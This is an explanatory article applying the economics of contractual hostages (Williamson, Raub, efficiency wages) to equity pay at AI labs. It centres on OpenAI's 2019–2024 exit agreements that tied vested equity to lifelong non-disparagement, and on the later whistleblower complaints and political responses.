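# Deferred equity and contractual hostages as tools for binding AI lab employees

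## What a contractual hostage is and how AI labs pay their staff

Companies that develop advanced AI pay much of their staff's wages in equity: shares, options to buy shares, or units whose value follows the company's. Employees usually receive it in instalments over several years, it can be hard to sell, and the contract may let the company keep or take back some of it if the employee leaves or misbehaves. Pay that someone earns now and receives later, often on conditions, is called deferred compensation. Employers use it mainly to stop people quitting. It may also hold people to their promises, since an employee who expects a few million dollars next year has a reason not to forfeit the money. Economists call such an asset a hostage, meaning something of value that one party to a deal loses if it breaks its promise.

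AI labs have more to protect than most employers. Training a large model produces a file of numbers called weights, and anyone who copies the file has the model without paying to train it. Training is very expensive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, put the computing commitments of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, at roughly $800 billion. Employees also know trade secrets, such as which training methods worked and which failed, that server security can't protect. People concerned with safety worry more about misuse. An insider who could run a very capable system without its safeguards, or quietly alter it, might do harm far beyond the company's own losses. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's core plan as using AI to build better AI, and if that works, inside access will become even more valuable. Criminal law and computer security address part of the danger. Pay may be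 able to address some of the rest, depending on how contractual hostages work.

### Why a hostage makes a promise believable

The modern theory comes largely from the economist Oliver Williamson. In *Credible Commitments* (1983), he studied trade that requires one side to make a specialised investment it cannot undo. Suppose a supplier builds a machine that is useful only for one customer's orders, after the customer promises to keep buying. Once the machine is built, the customer can cancel or demand a discount. A supplier who foresees this will refuse the job or charge for the risk. The customer therefore gains by putting up something it will lose if it cancels, because this makes its promise believable.

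Williamson (1985), in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism*, used a simple model to analyze the case. The customer places an order in one period and confirms or cancels it in the next, once it knows what the goods will sell for. The supplier sinks an amount k into the machine and must break even on average. With no hostage, the supplier can recover k only from confirmed orders, so it charges a higher price, and the customer turns down some goods that are worth more than they would cost to make. If the customer instead forfeits a hostage worth k to the supplier whenever it cancels, the price falls and the customer confirms exactly the orders worth filling. Someone might therefore offer a hostage unasked in order to get better terms. An engineer joining a lab is in the customer's position, and a lab that can rely on the engineer's promises may offer higher pay or wider access.

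Williamson distinguished credible commitments of this kind from credible threats. Both usually rest on an irreversible investment. A commitment supports an exchange that both sides want, while a threat is a one-sided move to gain an advantage over a rival, as when a firm builds excess capacity to deter new competitors. The same clause in an employment contract can be either. If a company and a recruit agree at the outset that theft will cost the recruit their equity, and the recruit's pay reflects the risk, the clause is a commitment. If the company brings up the clause years later to extract a new promise, it is using the clause as a threat.

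### How large the hostage has to be

The basic condition for deterrence is

p(H + S) ≥ G

where p is the chance that someone both detects the breach and punishes it, H is the value of the hostage to the person who gave it, S is the cost of all other penalties, such as prison or a ruined reputation, and G is the gain from breaking the promise. The left side is the expected loss. Dickens, Katz and colleagues (1989), in *Employee Crime and the Monitoring Puzzle*, derived a close relative of it for a worker tempted to shirk or steal: the bond the worker posts must be at least as large as the gain divided by the chance of detection.

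Friedman gives a simple example in *The Hostage Problem*. A buyer agrees to take a hundred bushels of rice next month at $10 a bushel. Just before delivery, another seller offers rice at $8. Breaking the deal would save the buyer $200, so G is 200. If the original seller is certain to notice and act, and the buyer faces no other penalty, a hostage worth $200 to the buyer is just enough.

Now suppose the buyer can pass off the refusal as a complaint about quality half the time. The hostage must then be worth $400. If exposure would also cost the buyer $100 in lost business elsewhere, a $300 hostage is enough, because the expected loss is still half of $400, or $200. But if the seller has only a one-in-a-hundred chance of finding out, H and S together must reach $20,000, twenty times the value of the rice. A low chance of detection, p, weakens a hostage more than almost anything else, and no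 plausible sum makes up for it once p gets close to zero.

The condition also assumes that a person deciding whether to break a promise considers only money. But G has to include anything else the person wants, such as revenge, a clear conscience or the favour of a foreign government, and an employer may have little idea how large G is.

### What a hostage does besides deter

*Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub, 2009) analyses the idea using a standard model called the Trust Game. One player, the trustor, decides whether to trust the other, the trustee. If the trustor withholds trust, both get a modest payoff. If the trustor trusts and the trustee honours that trust, both do better. But the trustee does best by abusing it, which leaves the trustor worse off than if they had never dealt. A rational trustor foresees the abuse and withholds trust, so both miss the higher payoff they would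 have got from honoured trust.

In a numerical example, each player gets 0 if the trustor withholds trust and 50 if the trustee honours it. If the trustee abuses trust, the trustee gets 80 and the trustor loses 30. Raub then lets the trustee move first and post a hostage, which the trustee loses only by abusing trust. The hostage works if its value to the trustee exceeds the extra payoff from abuse, which here is 30 (80 minus 50). This is the deterrence condition when detection is certain and there are no other penalties. The trustor then knows that the trustee prefers to honour trust, so the trustor trusts and both get 50.

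Deterring abuse in this way is the binding function of a hostage. Raub's model in *Hostage Posting as a Mechanism of Trust* (2004) includes this function and two others. A hostage can also compensate the trustor if things go wrong, and it can signal what sort of person the trustee is. Raub's main example is an employer who pays to train a professional and fears that the professional will then leave for a rival. A contract that requires the employee to repay part of the training costs if they quit early both binds the employee and compensates the employer. An employee who buys a house near the office also posts a hostage. The house binds the employee because moving again would be costly, but it doesn't compensate the employer if the employee leaves. Buying it also signals that the employee plans to stay, because someone who expected an outside offer soon would have little reason to buy.

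In Raub's model, a hostage signals reliability only if posting it is less of a burden for a reliable person than for an unreliable one. Otherwise both will post it and the trustor learns nothing. Pay that arrives over four years meets this condition fairly well when the unreliable person is someone who plans to leave after one. The employer learns much less from it about someone who plans to steal and expects never to be punished, because that person values the later instalments as much as anyone.

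A hostage can be worth too much as well as too little. If a trustee can lose it through bad luck, without any wrongdoing, a sensible trustee will refuse to post a very valuable one. The same uncertainty makes compensation matter more to the trustor. In the laboratory experiments that Raub reviews, hostages that compensate the trustor strongly affected trust.

The mechanism can also enforce bad promises. Raub takes an example from the economist Thomas Schelling, in which a kidnapper loses his nerve and wants to release his prisoner but fears that the prisoner will go to the police. Schelling's solution is for the prisoner to confess to a shameful act, or commit one in front of the kidnapper, who can then expose it if the prisoner talks. The secret serves as a hostage for the prisoner's silence. Both men are better off than they would be without a safe way to release the prisoner, but the police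 never hear of the crime.

### The danger that the holder seizes the hostage

A hostage that compensates its holder also gives the holder a reason to take it unfairly. In the rice deal, the seller could ask for a cash deposit in case the buyer backs out, but then the seller has a reason to keep the deposit and sell the rice to someone else. Dickens and colleagues describe the same problem in employment, where a firm gains by falsely accusing a worker of shirking and keeping the bond the worker posted.

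Williamson listed subtler ways for the holder to get the same result. The holder can provoke a breach by withholding information, or by following the letter of the contract while making cooperation impossible. It can exaggerate the losses the hostage is meant to cover. It can also exploit gaps in the wording, since no long contract foresees everything. People who see these risks will want better terms before they give a hostage, or will refuse to give one.

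One remedy is a hostage that its giver values and its holder does not. In Friedman's example, a rice buyer sends his eldest son to live with the seller until the buyer has accepted and paid for the rice. The son is precious to his father, but the seller has no use for him and therefore no reason to keep him. In Williamson's version, a king who loves his two daughters equally must send one abroad as security. He is better off sending the ugly one, because the other court will be less tempted to keep her.

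Williamson recommended the ugly princess, a hostage that the giver values but the holder does not, only for screening reliable partners from unreliable ones at the start. If the concern is a later breach, the supplier in his model needs a hostage that it values in full, because otherwise it loses money on a cancellation and raises its price. A hostage that the holder doesn't value is therefore safer for the giver but less useful to the holder. To protect against later breaches, Williamson looked to other safeguards, such as an arbitrator who knows the trade or an arrangement in which each side has something to lose.

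Another weakness of a worthless hostage is that its holder may not bother to carry out the punishment. Friedman tells of John Marshal, a baron in England's twelfth-century civil war, who gave King Stephen his son William as security for a promise to surrender Newbury Castle. John used the truce to bring in troops and supplies. When Stephen threatened to kill the boy, John answered that he had the means to make more sons. Stephen had overestimated how much John valued William. He also had nothing to gain from killing William once John had broken the deal, and he let him live. Game theorists likewise object to simple hostage models because a rational holder carries out a penalty only if the holder benefits from doing so at the time.

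Forfeited equity largely avoids Stephen's difficulty. When an employee loses unvested shares, the company does not have to issue them, and everyone else's stake is worth slightly more. The company profits from the punishment, so the threat is believable. The same profit makes equity a handsome princess, a hostage the company would like to keep, so the employee has to worry that the company will find a pretext for taking the shares.

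Sending the forfeited money to a third party does not fully solve this. Dickens and colleagues imagine a bond that goes to the Red Cross if the employer declares the worker a shirker. The employer gets none of the money, but it can still threaten to declare a breach unless the worker accepts lower pay or worse conditions, because it still decides whether a breach has happened. Giving that decision to an independent party would remove this leverage, if both sides could find one they trusted.

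Dickens and colleagues doubted that the danger of seizure constrains the typical employer. They argued that if workers feared seizure, they would accept lower wages from large firms with reputations to protect, but large firms in fact pay more. That evidence concerns ordinary American employers of the 1980s, whose workers rarely had several years' salary depending on the firm's goodwill.

### Pensions and rising wages as hostages

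Deferring a new recruit's pay can have much the same effect as asking for a deposit, which employers seldom do. Two lines of research in labour economics explain why.

*Law Enforcement, Malfeasance, and the Compensation of Enforcers* (Becker and Stigler, 1974) considers officials who can take bribes. An official compares the bribe with the chance of detection times what dismissal would cost. If the bribe is $10,000 and the chance of detection is one in ten, the official must have at least $100,000 at stake to be deterred. The government can raise the amount at stake by paying more than the official could earn elsewhere, especially late in the career, or by promising a pension that a corrupt official forfeits. Because this makes the job worth more than others, the government can recover the expense by charging an entrance fee. The fee is in effect a bond, which the official gets back by staying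 honest. Under the related theory of efficiency wages, pay above the market rate gives workers more to lose from dismissal. *Pension Forfeiture and Police Misconduct* (Johnsen and Marcus, 2020) applies this theory to American police officers and their pensions.

In 1979 the economist Edward Lazear made a similar argument about ordinary careers, in which wages tend to rise with age faster than productivity does. As the economist Kevin Lang summarizes it, workers post a bond by accepting low wages at first, recover it through higher wages later, and lose it if the firm catches them shirking and dismisses them. For example, a worker who produces $100,000 of value a year might earn $80,000 a year for the first ten years and $120,000 a year for the next ten. Ignoring interest, the firm holds $200,000 of that worker's pay by the end of the tenth year. Late in their careers, workers earn more than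 they produce and would like to stay longer than the firm can afford, which was Lazear's explanation for mandatory retirement.

Firms monitor their staff much more than they should need to if bonds work so well. In the simplest model that Dickens and colleagues studied, the cheapest policy is to spend nothing on monitoring, pay the going wage and demand a bond large enough to make up for the small chance of catching misconduct. Yet in 1983 about 7% of workers in the American private sector outside farming were supervisors or inspectors, and businesses were spending some $12 billion a year on security.

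Dickens and colleagues considered several explanations for why firms do not rely on large bonds to deter misconduct, and found two most plausible. The first is that common-law courts refuse to enforce contract terms they regard as penalties, meaning sums well above the loss the breach caused, yet a bond must be that large to deter offences that are rarely detected. The second is that harsh bonds insult the honest majority, who may then work less willingly. Courts have not usually treated dismissal as a penalty, even when the worker loses far more in future pay than the firm lost through the offence, which gives deferred pay a legal advantage over an explicit deposit. American law restricts the most obvious form of deferred pay, the pension, by requiring it to become the worker's own after a set number of years, but those rules generally do not cover ordinary stock grants.

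### Promises that no court will enforce

Thomas Hobbes held that words alone are too weak to bind people, and that some power must force them to keep their agreements. Kronman (1985), in *Contract Law and the State of Nature*, took up the situation Hobbes feared, in which people want to trade but no state holds them to their word. Hostages matter most in that situation, because someone who holds a hostage can punish a broken promise without proving anything to a judge or finding an officer to collect a debt. Friedman's oldest example comes from Norse myth. The gods want to bind the wolf Fenrir and promise to free him if he cannot break the fetter. No authority stands above the gods, so Fenrir insists that one of them, Tyr, keep a hand in his mouth. The gods want the wolf bound more than Fenrir guessed, so they break their promise anyway and Tyr loses the hand.

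People use hostages even where courts work. Williamson's term for this is private ordering, which means keeping promises through arrangements the parties make themselves, with little reliance on the state. Courts are slow, they struggle with complicated facts, and they can award only what the loser is able to pay. An engineer who gave a lab's model weights to a rival could never cover the loss out of savings. Private ordering seldom escapes the law entirely, though, and Williamson accepted the common description of it as bargaining "in the shadow of the law". How much the law matters in the case of equity depends on who holds the equity.

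### Grants, vesting and sales of private shares

A lab typically promises a newly hired engineer a grant of equity, which is a stated number of shares, options or units. The equity vests when it becomes the employee's own under the contract. The most familiar schedule at American technology companies lasts four years and begins with a one-year cliff, which means that nothing vests before the first anniversary. A quarter of the grant vests on that day, and the rest vests monthly or quarterly. Some companies use faster or slower schedules.

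An employee with a $4 million grant that vests monthly over four years, with a one-year cliff, gets nothing if they leave after eleven months. If they leave after eighteen months, they keep $1.5 million and forfeit $2.5 million. After three years only $1 million remains unvested, so the hostage shrinks as the employee gains seniority and, very often, access. Companies counter this with new grants. A rising share price can have the same effect because it makes the unvested shares worth more.

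The form of the equity also affects how hard it is to leave. An option is a right to buy shares at a fixed price. Employees who leave commonly have only a few months to use it, and they may need cash for both the purchase and the tax on shares they cannot yet sell. Restricted stock units are promises to deliver shares later. At private companies, they often require both that the employee serve a set time and that the company be sold or listed on a stock exchange. OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, for years used profit units of its own design.

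Shares in a private company have no public market, and selling them often requires the company's consent. Staff therefore rely on tender offers, which are organised sales in which equity holders can sell for cash. The company decides when to hold one, who may take part and how much each person may sell. According to *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026), an article from the Chinese business news outlet 36氪, about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of equity in October 2025, at a price that valued the company at $500 billion. OpenAI capped sales at $30 million a person and required sellers to have held their equity for two years. About 75 people reached the cap, and the others sold an average of roughly $8.3 million each.

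These sales have become routine. OpenAI and Anthropic staff had cashed out a total of $14 billion by June 2026, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026). A further OpenAI sale of about $7 billion, at a valuation of $852 billion, was reported that August. 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026) says that OpenAI itself bought these shares from current and former employees, whereas outside investors had been the buyers in earlier sales. Some staff prefer to wait. Earlier in the year, Anthropic employees sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion of shares that investors reportedly wanted to buy, possibly because the employees expected a better price after a stock-market listing.

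Once a company's shares trade on an exchange and any initial ban on insider sales has ended, employees can sell their vested shares without an invitation from the company. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which begins the listing process in the United States, on October 26. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, expected OpenAI to follow in 2027.

Unvested equity, vested equity and cash differ in who has to act when an employer wants to punish a broken promise. Forfeiture is the loss of pay or equity that the company has not yet paid out or delivered. With unvested equity, the company can impose forfeiture by withholding the shares, and an employee who objects must sue. Vested equity belongs to the employee, so the company needs a contract term that lets it cancel the equity or buy it back at a low price. A private company can also take the milder step of excluding the employee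 from the next tender offer. The employee then keeps the equity but may have to wait years to sell it.

A clawback takes back pay or equity that has already vested or reached the employee. Unless the employee gives in, the company usually has to go to court and prove the breach. It may also have to persuade a judge that the clause is not a penalty, and then it has to collect the money. These steps lower p, the probability in the deterrence condition that a punishment is carried out. Ten million dollars in an employee's bank account is therefore a much weaker hostage than ten million in shares that vest next year, even if the contract puts both at risk in the same words.

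## OpenAI's departure agreements, 2019 to 2024

From 2019 until May 2024, OpenAI's contracts made departing employees' vested equity depend on signing a further agreement that banned criticism of the company for life. This condition made vested equity a stronger hostage than it normally is, since it already belongs to the employee and a company that wants it back usually has to sue. Kelsey Piper's *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't* (2024), a Vox article, made the arrangement public on 17 May, and OpenAI dropped most of it within a week.

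### Profit participation units and the 60-day rule

OpenAI was then a "capped-profit" company controlled by a nonprofit. It paid staff partly in profit participation units, which gave the holder a claim on future profits and worked much like restricted stock units with capped returns. Piper's second report, which Vox published on 22 May with key documents attached, noted that equity often made up most of an employee's expected pay. Holders who wanted cash had to wait for a tender offer.

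Recruits signed paperwork about the units when they joined. One line required departing employees to sign a "general release" within 60 days or lose their vested units. A general release ordinarily means a release of claims, so even a careful reader would have expected to give up only the right to sue. Former employees told Piper they had given the line little thought.

Departing employees received a letter repeating the condition. It said anyone with vested units was "required to sign a release of claims agreement within 60 days" to keep them. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, its vice president of people, signed the letter.

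The agreement that came with it went far beyond a release of claims. It included a non-disparagement clause with no end date and a non-disclosure agreement. Piper found that even admitting the agreement existed would violate its terms. Signers also promised not to recruit OpenAI's staff, to take disputes to private arbitration, and not to "interfere" with the company's relations with its employees, suppliers or investors. Someone who signed and later broke these terms could also lose their vested equity, so OpenAI could use the same equity to get people to sign and to enforce what they signed.

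Secrecy helped the arrangement last for five years. People who had signed could not warn colleagues about the terms, and recruits could not ask for higher pay to offset a risk they did not know about. In Williamson's model, the customer offers a hostage in order to get a lower price. OpenAI's staff got no such benefit because most did not know they had given a hostage.

The agreements' legal basis was doubtful, partly because American contract law generally enforces a promise only if the other side gives something in return (called consideration). Employers commonly pay severance for a departing employee's signature. In the OpenAI agreement that Vox reviewed, the only consideration was equity the employee had already earned. Brad Lightcap, the chief operating officer, signed that agreement for the company.

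The meaning of "general release" was also in doubt, because the joining paperwork did not define the term. If it meant whatever OpenAI chose to write, the company could have demanded anything in exchange for letting employees keep their vested units. If it meant an ordinary release of claims, OpenAI had no right to insist on the additional terms, although an employee who signed the longer document might still be bound by it. OpenAI withdrew the terms before any court ruled on them.

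The units could still serve as a hostage even though OpenAI's legal position was weak. OpenAI controlled the holding company that handled them, so it could cancel the units first and leave the former employee to sue, and few people would risk most of their savings on their own reading of two words in a contract.

### Seven days to sign

Some employees had less time than the 60-day limit allowed. In two cases that Vox reviewed, the exit documents expired after seven days. When one employee asked for another week to study them, a company representative replied that the agreement required a signature within seven days. The company warned a second employee, who wanted two more weeks, that failing to sign "could impact your equity", and added that it was "just doing things by the book".

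The one-week deadline made the hostage more effective because it left departing employees very little time to find an employment lawyer, explain an unusual form of equity and get advice on a long contract. A good lawyer might have told them that the clause was open to challenge, but without advice they had to rely on what the company said about it.

Chambord Benton-Hayes, a California employment lawyer, told Vox that threatening to take back vested equity was "egregious and unusual". Most of the former employees gave in. One who refused and hired a lawyer received a new set of documents with a different threat.

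### Shutting former staff out of share sales

The new documents no longer included a warning that OpenAI might cancel this employee's units. They stated that unless he signed, he could not take part in any future tender offer or other sale that the company sponsored or facilitated while it remained private. Vox also found that the holding company's incorporation documents gave OpenAI absolute discretion over who could sell.

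An excluded former employee still owns every unit, but a unit that its owner cannot sell is worth only the profits it may pay out and the price it may fetch if the company ever lists its shares. Suppose a former employee's units would sell for $2 million today if the owner were allowed to sell them, and would bring the same sum at a listing eight years from now. At a discount rate of 15% a year, the excluded units are worth about $650,000 today, so exclusion has cost the owner about two-thirds of their value. If the company never lists, the owner could lose nearly all of it.

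A fast-rising share price reduces this loss, because the shares gain value while the owner waits. It doesn't help an owner who needs cash for a house or a tax bill, or who doesn't want most of their wealth in one risky company.

For OpenAI, exclusion had practical advantages over a clawback. The company did not have to take anything or prove a breach, and its executives could truthfully say that they had never taken vested equity from anyone. OpenAI also gained little by excluding someone, because the units stayed with their owner. Exclusion therefore comes close to Williamson's "ugly princess", a hostage that the holder has little desire to keep, which should have reduced the temptation to abuse it. But OpenAI also lost almost nothing by excluding someone, so the threat was easy to make and to carry out.

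Former staff had reason to take it seriously, because OpenAI already treated them differently in these sales. CNBC's *OpenAI ex-employees worry about company's control over their millions of dollars* (2024) reports that the company had held three rounds by June 2024: in mid-2021, from April to June 2023, and from November 2023 to March 2024. Former employees typically sold months after current ones. In at least two rounds, they could sell up to $2 million of equity each, while current employees could sell up to $10 million. At one round a year, a former employee with $10 million of units would have needed five years to sell what a current employee could sell in one round.

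People who had joined competitors were in a separate group and dealt directly with OpenAI or with buyers it had approved. OpenAI said that the law required it to give everyone in a tender offer the same information, which had included financial data and details of unannounced negotiations with Microsoft. It said it dealt with current and former staff separately to avoid delaying sales for current staff. Those are ordinary business reasons. Doug Brayley, a lawyer at Ropes & Gray, told CNBC that private companies generally have a lot of discretion over such sales. Other lawyers thought that penalising people for joining rivals might be open to legal challenge, especially in California.

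To take part, a former employee had to comply with "all applicable company policies, as determined by OpenAI". OpenAI therefore both decided who deserved the penalty and applied it. Dickens and colleagues had described the same danger in their Red Cross example.

CNBC also found that a document for Aestas, a company OpenAI set up to manage the sales, let OpenAI buy out former employees' interests at any time for cash equal to their "Fair Market Value". This would let OpenAI force out a former employee who was willing to wait for a public listing. Former employees were especially worried because, whenever they received units, they had sent the IRS a form that gave the units' fair market value as $0. They asked whether OpenAI could now buy them out for nothing.

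A tax valuation from the day of a grant would be a poor guide to the price years later, particularly once investors had paid millions for the same units. OpenAI told CNBC that it had never required anyone to sell at $0. Even so, a former employee who received such a demand would have had to dispute the price after losing the units.

### Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal

Daniel Kokotajlo joined OpenAI as a governance researcher in 2022 and resigned two years later, having lost confidence that the company would act responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence (AI at least as capable as people across most kinds of work). He refused to sign the exit agreement and expected to lose his equity as a result. TIME's *Daniel Kokotajlo* put the equity at about $2 million. Kokotajlo wrote in an online discussion that it was hard to value but probably made up at least 85% of his family's net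 worth.

He wanted to remain free to criticise OpenAI, though he had no particular disclosure in mind and was not yet sure what he would want to say. Refusing did not free him from every restriction, because he had accepted duties of confidentiality when he joined. In exchange for giving up about $2 million, he expected to keep the right to state his opinion of OpenAI.

The deterrence condition from the economics of hostages explains why this was rare, and why most of his colleagues signed when they faced the same choice. The company is almost certain to notice public criticism, so p is close to one and the expected loss from speaking was nearly the full $2 million. His gain, G, included no money, only the value he placed on a clear conscience and the freedom to speak.

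People in the AI safety community discussed raising money to compensate Kokotajlo, which would also have encouraged others to refuse to sign. Some argued for funding a lawsuit instead, because a ruling against the clause could free every former employee, while reimbursement would help one person at a time and leave OpenAI with the forfeited units. By the end of May 2024, Kokotajlo had confirmed that he still had his vested equity, so neither plan was needed to restore it.

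He therefore lost far less than he had expected. The threat was no less serious for the people who gave in to it, since nobody could know when the 60 days ran out that a news story would change the outcome. They also stood to lose more than it seemed at the time. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024) reported that a share sale in February 2024 valued OpenAI at $86 billion. The August 2026 sale valued it at about ten times as much. Each unit will have risen by less than that, because the company issued new equity in between, but someone who forfeited $2 million in units they would otherwise have kept would have lost several times that sum by 2026.

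### OpenAI's account and the signatures

OpenAI did not comment in time for Piper's first article. After it appeared, a spokesperson said that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Sources close to OpenAI told Piper they understood this to be a change of policy. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

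Sam Altman, the chief executive, apologised on X the next day. "Vested equity is vested equity, full stop," he wrote. He acknowledged that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, but said OpenAI had never used it. He called the episode one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" while running the company, and said he had not known about the practice but should have. He added that his staff had already been correcting the standard paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement could contact him.

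Kwon gave staff a similar account in a message leaked to Vox. He acknowledged that the provision dated from 2019, said the team had caught it about a month earlier, and took the blame for how long it had lasted. Altman, Kwon and Lightcap answered employees' questions at the regular company meeting on 22 May.

The same day, Vox published documents that made the denials harder to believe. Altman had signed the holding company's incorporation documents on 10 April 2023, thirteen months before his apology. Under those documents, former employees would lose their vested equity if they did not sign a general release within 60 days. OpenAI could also reduce the vested equity of anyone it dismissed to zero, "at the sole and absolute discretion of the company". OpenAI had told the former employee with the lawyer that these documents gave it authority over his units.

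Vox asked whether the clauses could have got into the documents without Altman's knowledge. OpenAI did not answer directly, but Kwon said the company was sorry for the distress it had caused and was working to fix the problem.

Gizmodo took the documents to suggest that Altman knew, but they do not prove it. Many chief executives sign long documents drafted by lawyers without reading every clause. Altman's signature shows that he formally approved these powers and could have learned of them. Kwon would find it harder to say he did not know, because the separation letter bearing his signature stated the condition plainly. OpenAI's representatives were also pressing departing employees to sign within seven days that spring, so people inside the company were using the provision whether or not its leaders knew about it.

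### The release of former staff

On 22 and 23 May, after Altman's apology, OpenAI removed non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit paperwork and wrote to former employees to release them from the ones they had signed. It told them it had not cancelled and would not cancel any vested units, whether or not they had signed. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), the release covered a majority of past employees and excluded cases in which "the nondisparagement provision was mutual".

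In a mutual clause, the company also promises not to criticise the employee, so OpenAI could argue that it had no right to end the deal alone. But it could have offered to give up its own side of the bargain. Senior former employees are the most likely to have negotiated such terms, and they also know the most about the company. Piper believed that the exception covered Ilya Sutskever, the former chief scientist, and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had come from OpenAI.

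Outsiders had difficulty checking how far the release extended. Anyone still bound by the secrecy term could not say so, and few prominent former employees announced that they were free. This mattered because former OpenAI staff had gone on to work in AI policy and safety evaluation, where others relied on them for a frank view of the company. One former employee who had signed thought that the clause had probably made little difference to such work and that some signers had never noticed it. He attributed the lack of announcements to lingering legal doubts and a wish to stay out of a controversy. Piper was in touch with about half a dozen people who confirmed their release and knew of nobody outside the exception whom OpenAI had refused to release. Some who had signed before 2019 had to write in to request their release.

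OpenAI's promise not to cancel equity did not at first settle who could sell it. In late May, a former employee wrote to ask whether the company would exclude anyone from a tender offer or force anyone to sell, and under what circumstances. He had received no answer when CNBC reported this on 11 June. OpenAI told CNBC that all eligible former employees had been able to sell at the same price in the past, whatever they had signed, and that it did not expect this to change. This assurance was limited, because some former employees could sell only a fifth as much as current employees. Later that month, OpenAI told staff that current and former employees would take part equally in its annual sales. Fortune (2024) mentioned the change when the next sale took place in December.

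### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to regulators

On 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI labs published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were from OpenAI and two from Google DeepMind, according to Whistleblower Network News' *Open Letter from OpenAI Employees Highlights Concerns Around Oversight and Whistleblower Protections* (2024). The signatories, who included Kokotajlo, argued that AI companies have strong financial reasons to avoid oversight. They asked for protection from retaliation, anonymous ways to raise concerns and a culture that accepts open criticism.

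OpenAI had by then given up its ban on criticism, but the letter's signatories also wanted exemptions from non-disclosure agreements for warnings about risk. All former employees still had ordinary duties of confidentiality. They could now call the company reckless but could not necessarily reveal their evidence, and without it their criticism was easy to dismiss.

The same month, anonymous whistleblowers filed a complaint against OpenAI with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets and forbids companies to impede people who want to report to it. The Washington Post (2024) disclosed the complaint on 13 July, after obtaining a letter that the whistleblowers' lawyers had sent to the commission. Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Leaked SEC Whistleblower Complaint Challenges OpenAI on Illegal Non-Disclosure Agreements* (2024), a press release from the law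 firm, listed four alleged violations:

- The non-disparagement clauses made no exception for reporting securities violations to the SEC.
- Employees needed the company's consent before they disclosed confidential information to federal authorities.
- Employees had to keep secret agreements that were themselves unlawful.
- Employees had to waive the rewards that Congress had created for whistleblowers.

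The waiver matters because a whistleblower reward can make up for the loss of equity held hostage. The SEC can pay a whistleblower between 10% and 30% of the money it collects in a successful case with sanctions above $1 million, according to Debevoise's *Preparing for AI Whistleblowers* (2026). In a case that brought in $20 million, the reward would be at least $2 million, about as much as Kokotajlo expected to lose. If the allegation is correct, OpenAI's agreements threatened people's equity and also took away this possible compensation.

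The lawyers asked the SEC to inspect every OpenAI contract with a non-disclosure agreement, fine the company for each improper agreement, and require it to inform past and present staff of their rights. They did not think the May reversal had settled the matter. In 2015 the SEC had penalised KBR, an engineering contractor, even though KBR had agreed to correct its wording. OpenAI told the Post that its whistleblower policy already protected employees' right to make protected disclosures, and that it had removed the non-disparagement terms from its departure process.

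In the following weeks, five senators led by Brian Schatz sent OpenAI a letter, published by Schatz's office, asking it to confirm that it would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements. They also asked it to remove any other terms it could use against employees who raised concerns in public, such as exclusion from tender offers. Kwon replied on 31 July that OpenAI would not enforce non-disparagement agreements except mutual ones, NDTV (2024) reported. In response to the second request, he repeated that the company would not cancel vested equity, but this did not address exclusion from tender offers.

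Senator Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican who has long campaigned for whistleblowers, wrote to Altman the next day. Grassley (2024) asked for copies of any revised agreements and for details of every SEC investigation of OpenAI since 2023. He also asked how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether OpenAI had granted it. This question was central to the complaint, because a record of such requests would show that staff believed they needed the company's consent.

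OpenAI had until 15 August to reply. It immediately responded that it had voided the non-disparagement provisions in May, had updated its documents, and had a policy that protected reports to any government agency (Press Herald, *Senator joins growing calls for OpenAI to prove it's not silencing staff*, 2024). Altman added that it had also voided the provisions that allowed it to cancel vested equity. Grassley's staff had asked for the agreements twice in July and had still not received them.

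By late 2026, neither the SEC nor OpenAI had announced a penalty or settlement arising from the complaint, and one had probably become less likely. Debevoise observed in March 2026 that the SEC was placing less emphasis on companies that obstruct whistleblowers, and that its rewards to whistleblowers had fallen to $60 million in the 2025 financial year. The SEC still fined the retailer Foot Locker in May 2026 over separation agreements that discouraged senior staff from reporting, according to Morrison Foerster's *Top 5 SEC Enforcement Developments for May 2026* (2026).

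OpenAI's treatment of internal critics became an issue again that autumn because it had fired safety staff. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded from the firings that AI labs alone still decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. Twenty House Democrats then asked Altman to protect whistleblowers, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’*. The promises of 2024 concerned vested equity and the terms of departure. The company could still dismiss employees, who ordinarily lose their unvested equity when dismissed.

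### Critics, thieves and the same forfeiture

OpenAI held its former employees' equity as a hostage and also decided whether they had forfeited it. They could lose the value of their units by failing to sign the departure agreement in time, by criticising the company after signing, by revealing confidential information or the agreement itself, or by breaking a policy that OpenAI interpreted. Dismissal for any reason could have the same result. None of the terms that Vox and CNBC described was specific to theft of model weights, sabotage or misuse of a system.

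Some of the agreements' terms would have covered theft incidentally. A former employee who passed secrets to a rival would have broken the confidentiality terms, and OpenAI could have dismissed a thief who was still on staff and reduced their units to zero. That power over dismissed employees was the nearest thing in the documents to a restraint on a rogue insider, because it applied while people still had access and it reached equity that had already vested. An engineer three years into a four-year schedule on a $4 million grant would risk only the last $1 million under ordinary forfeiture, but the whole $4 million under OpenAI's clause.

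OpenAI could still have deterred theft and sabotage with a clause limited to those acts. Under the clause as written, an engineer who wanted to complain about safety had as much to fear as one who wanted to steal. *OpenAI #8* summarises the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed, and warns that it gives only his side. According to that summary, he had written a memo criticising the company's cybersecurity. The summary does not show that OpenAI used the clause against him. But employees who report poor protection against theft help to guard the model weights, and a clause that covers every dismissal gives them a reason to keep quiet.

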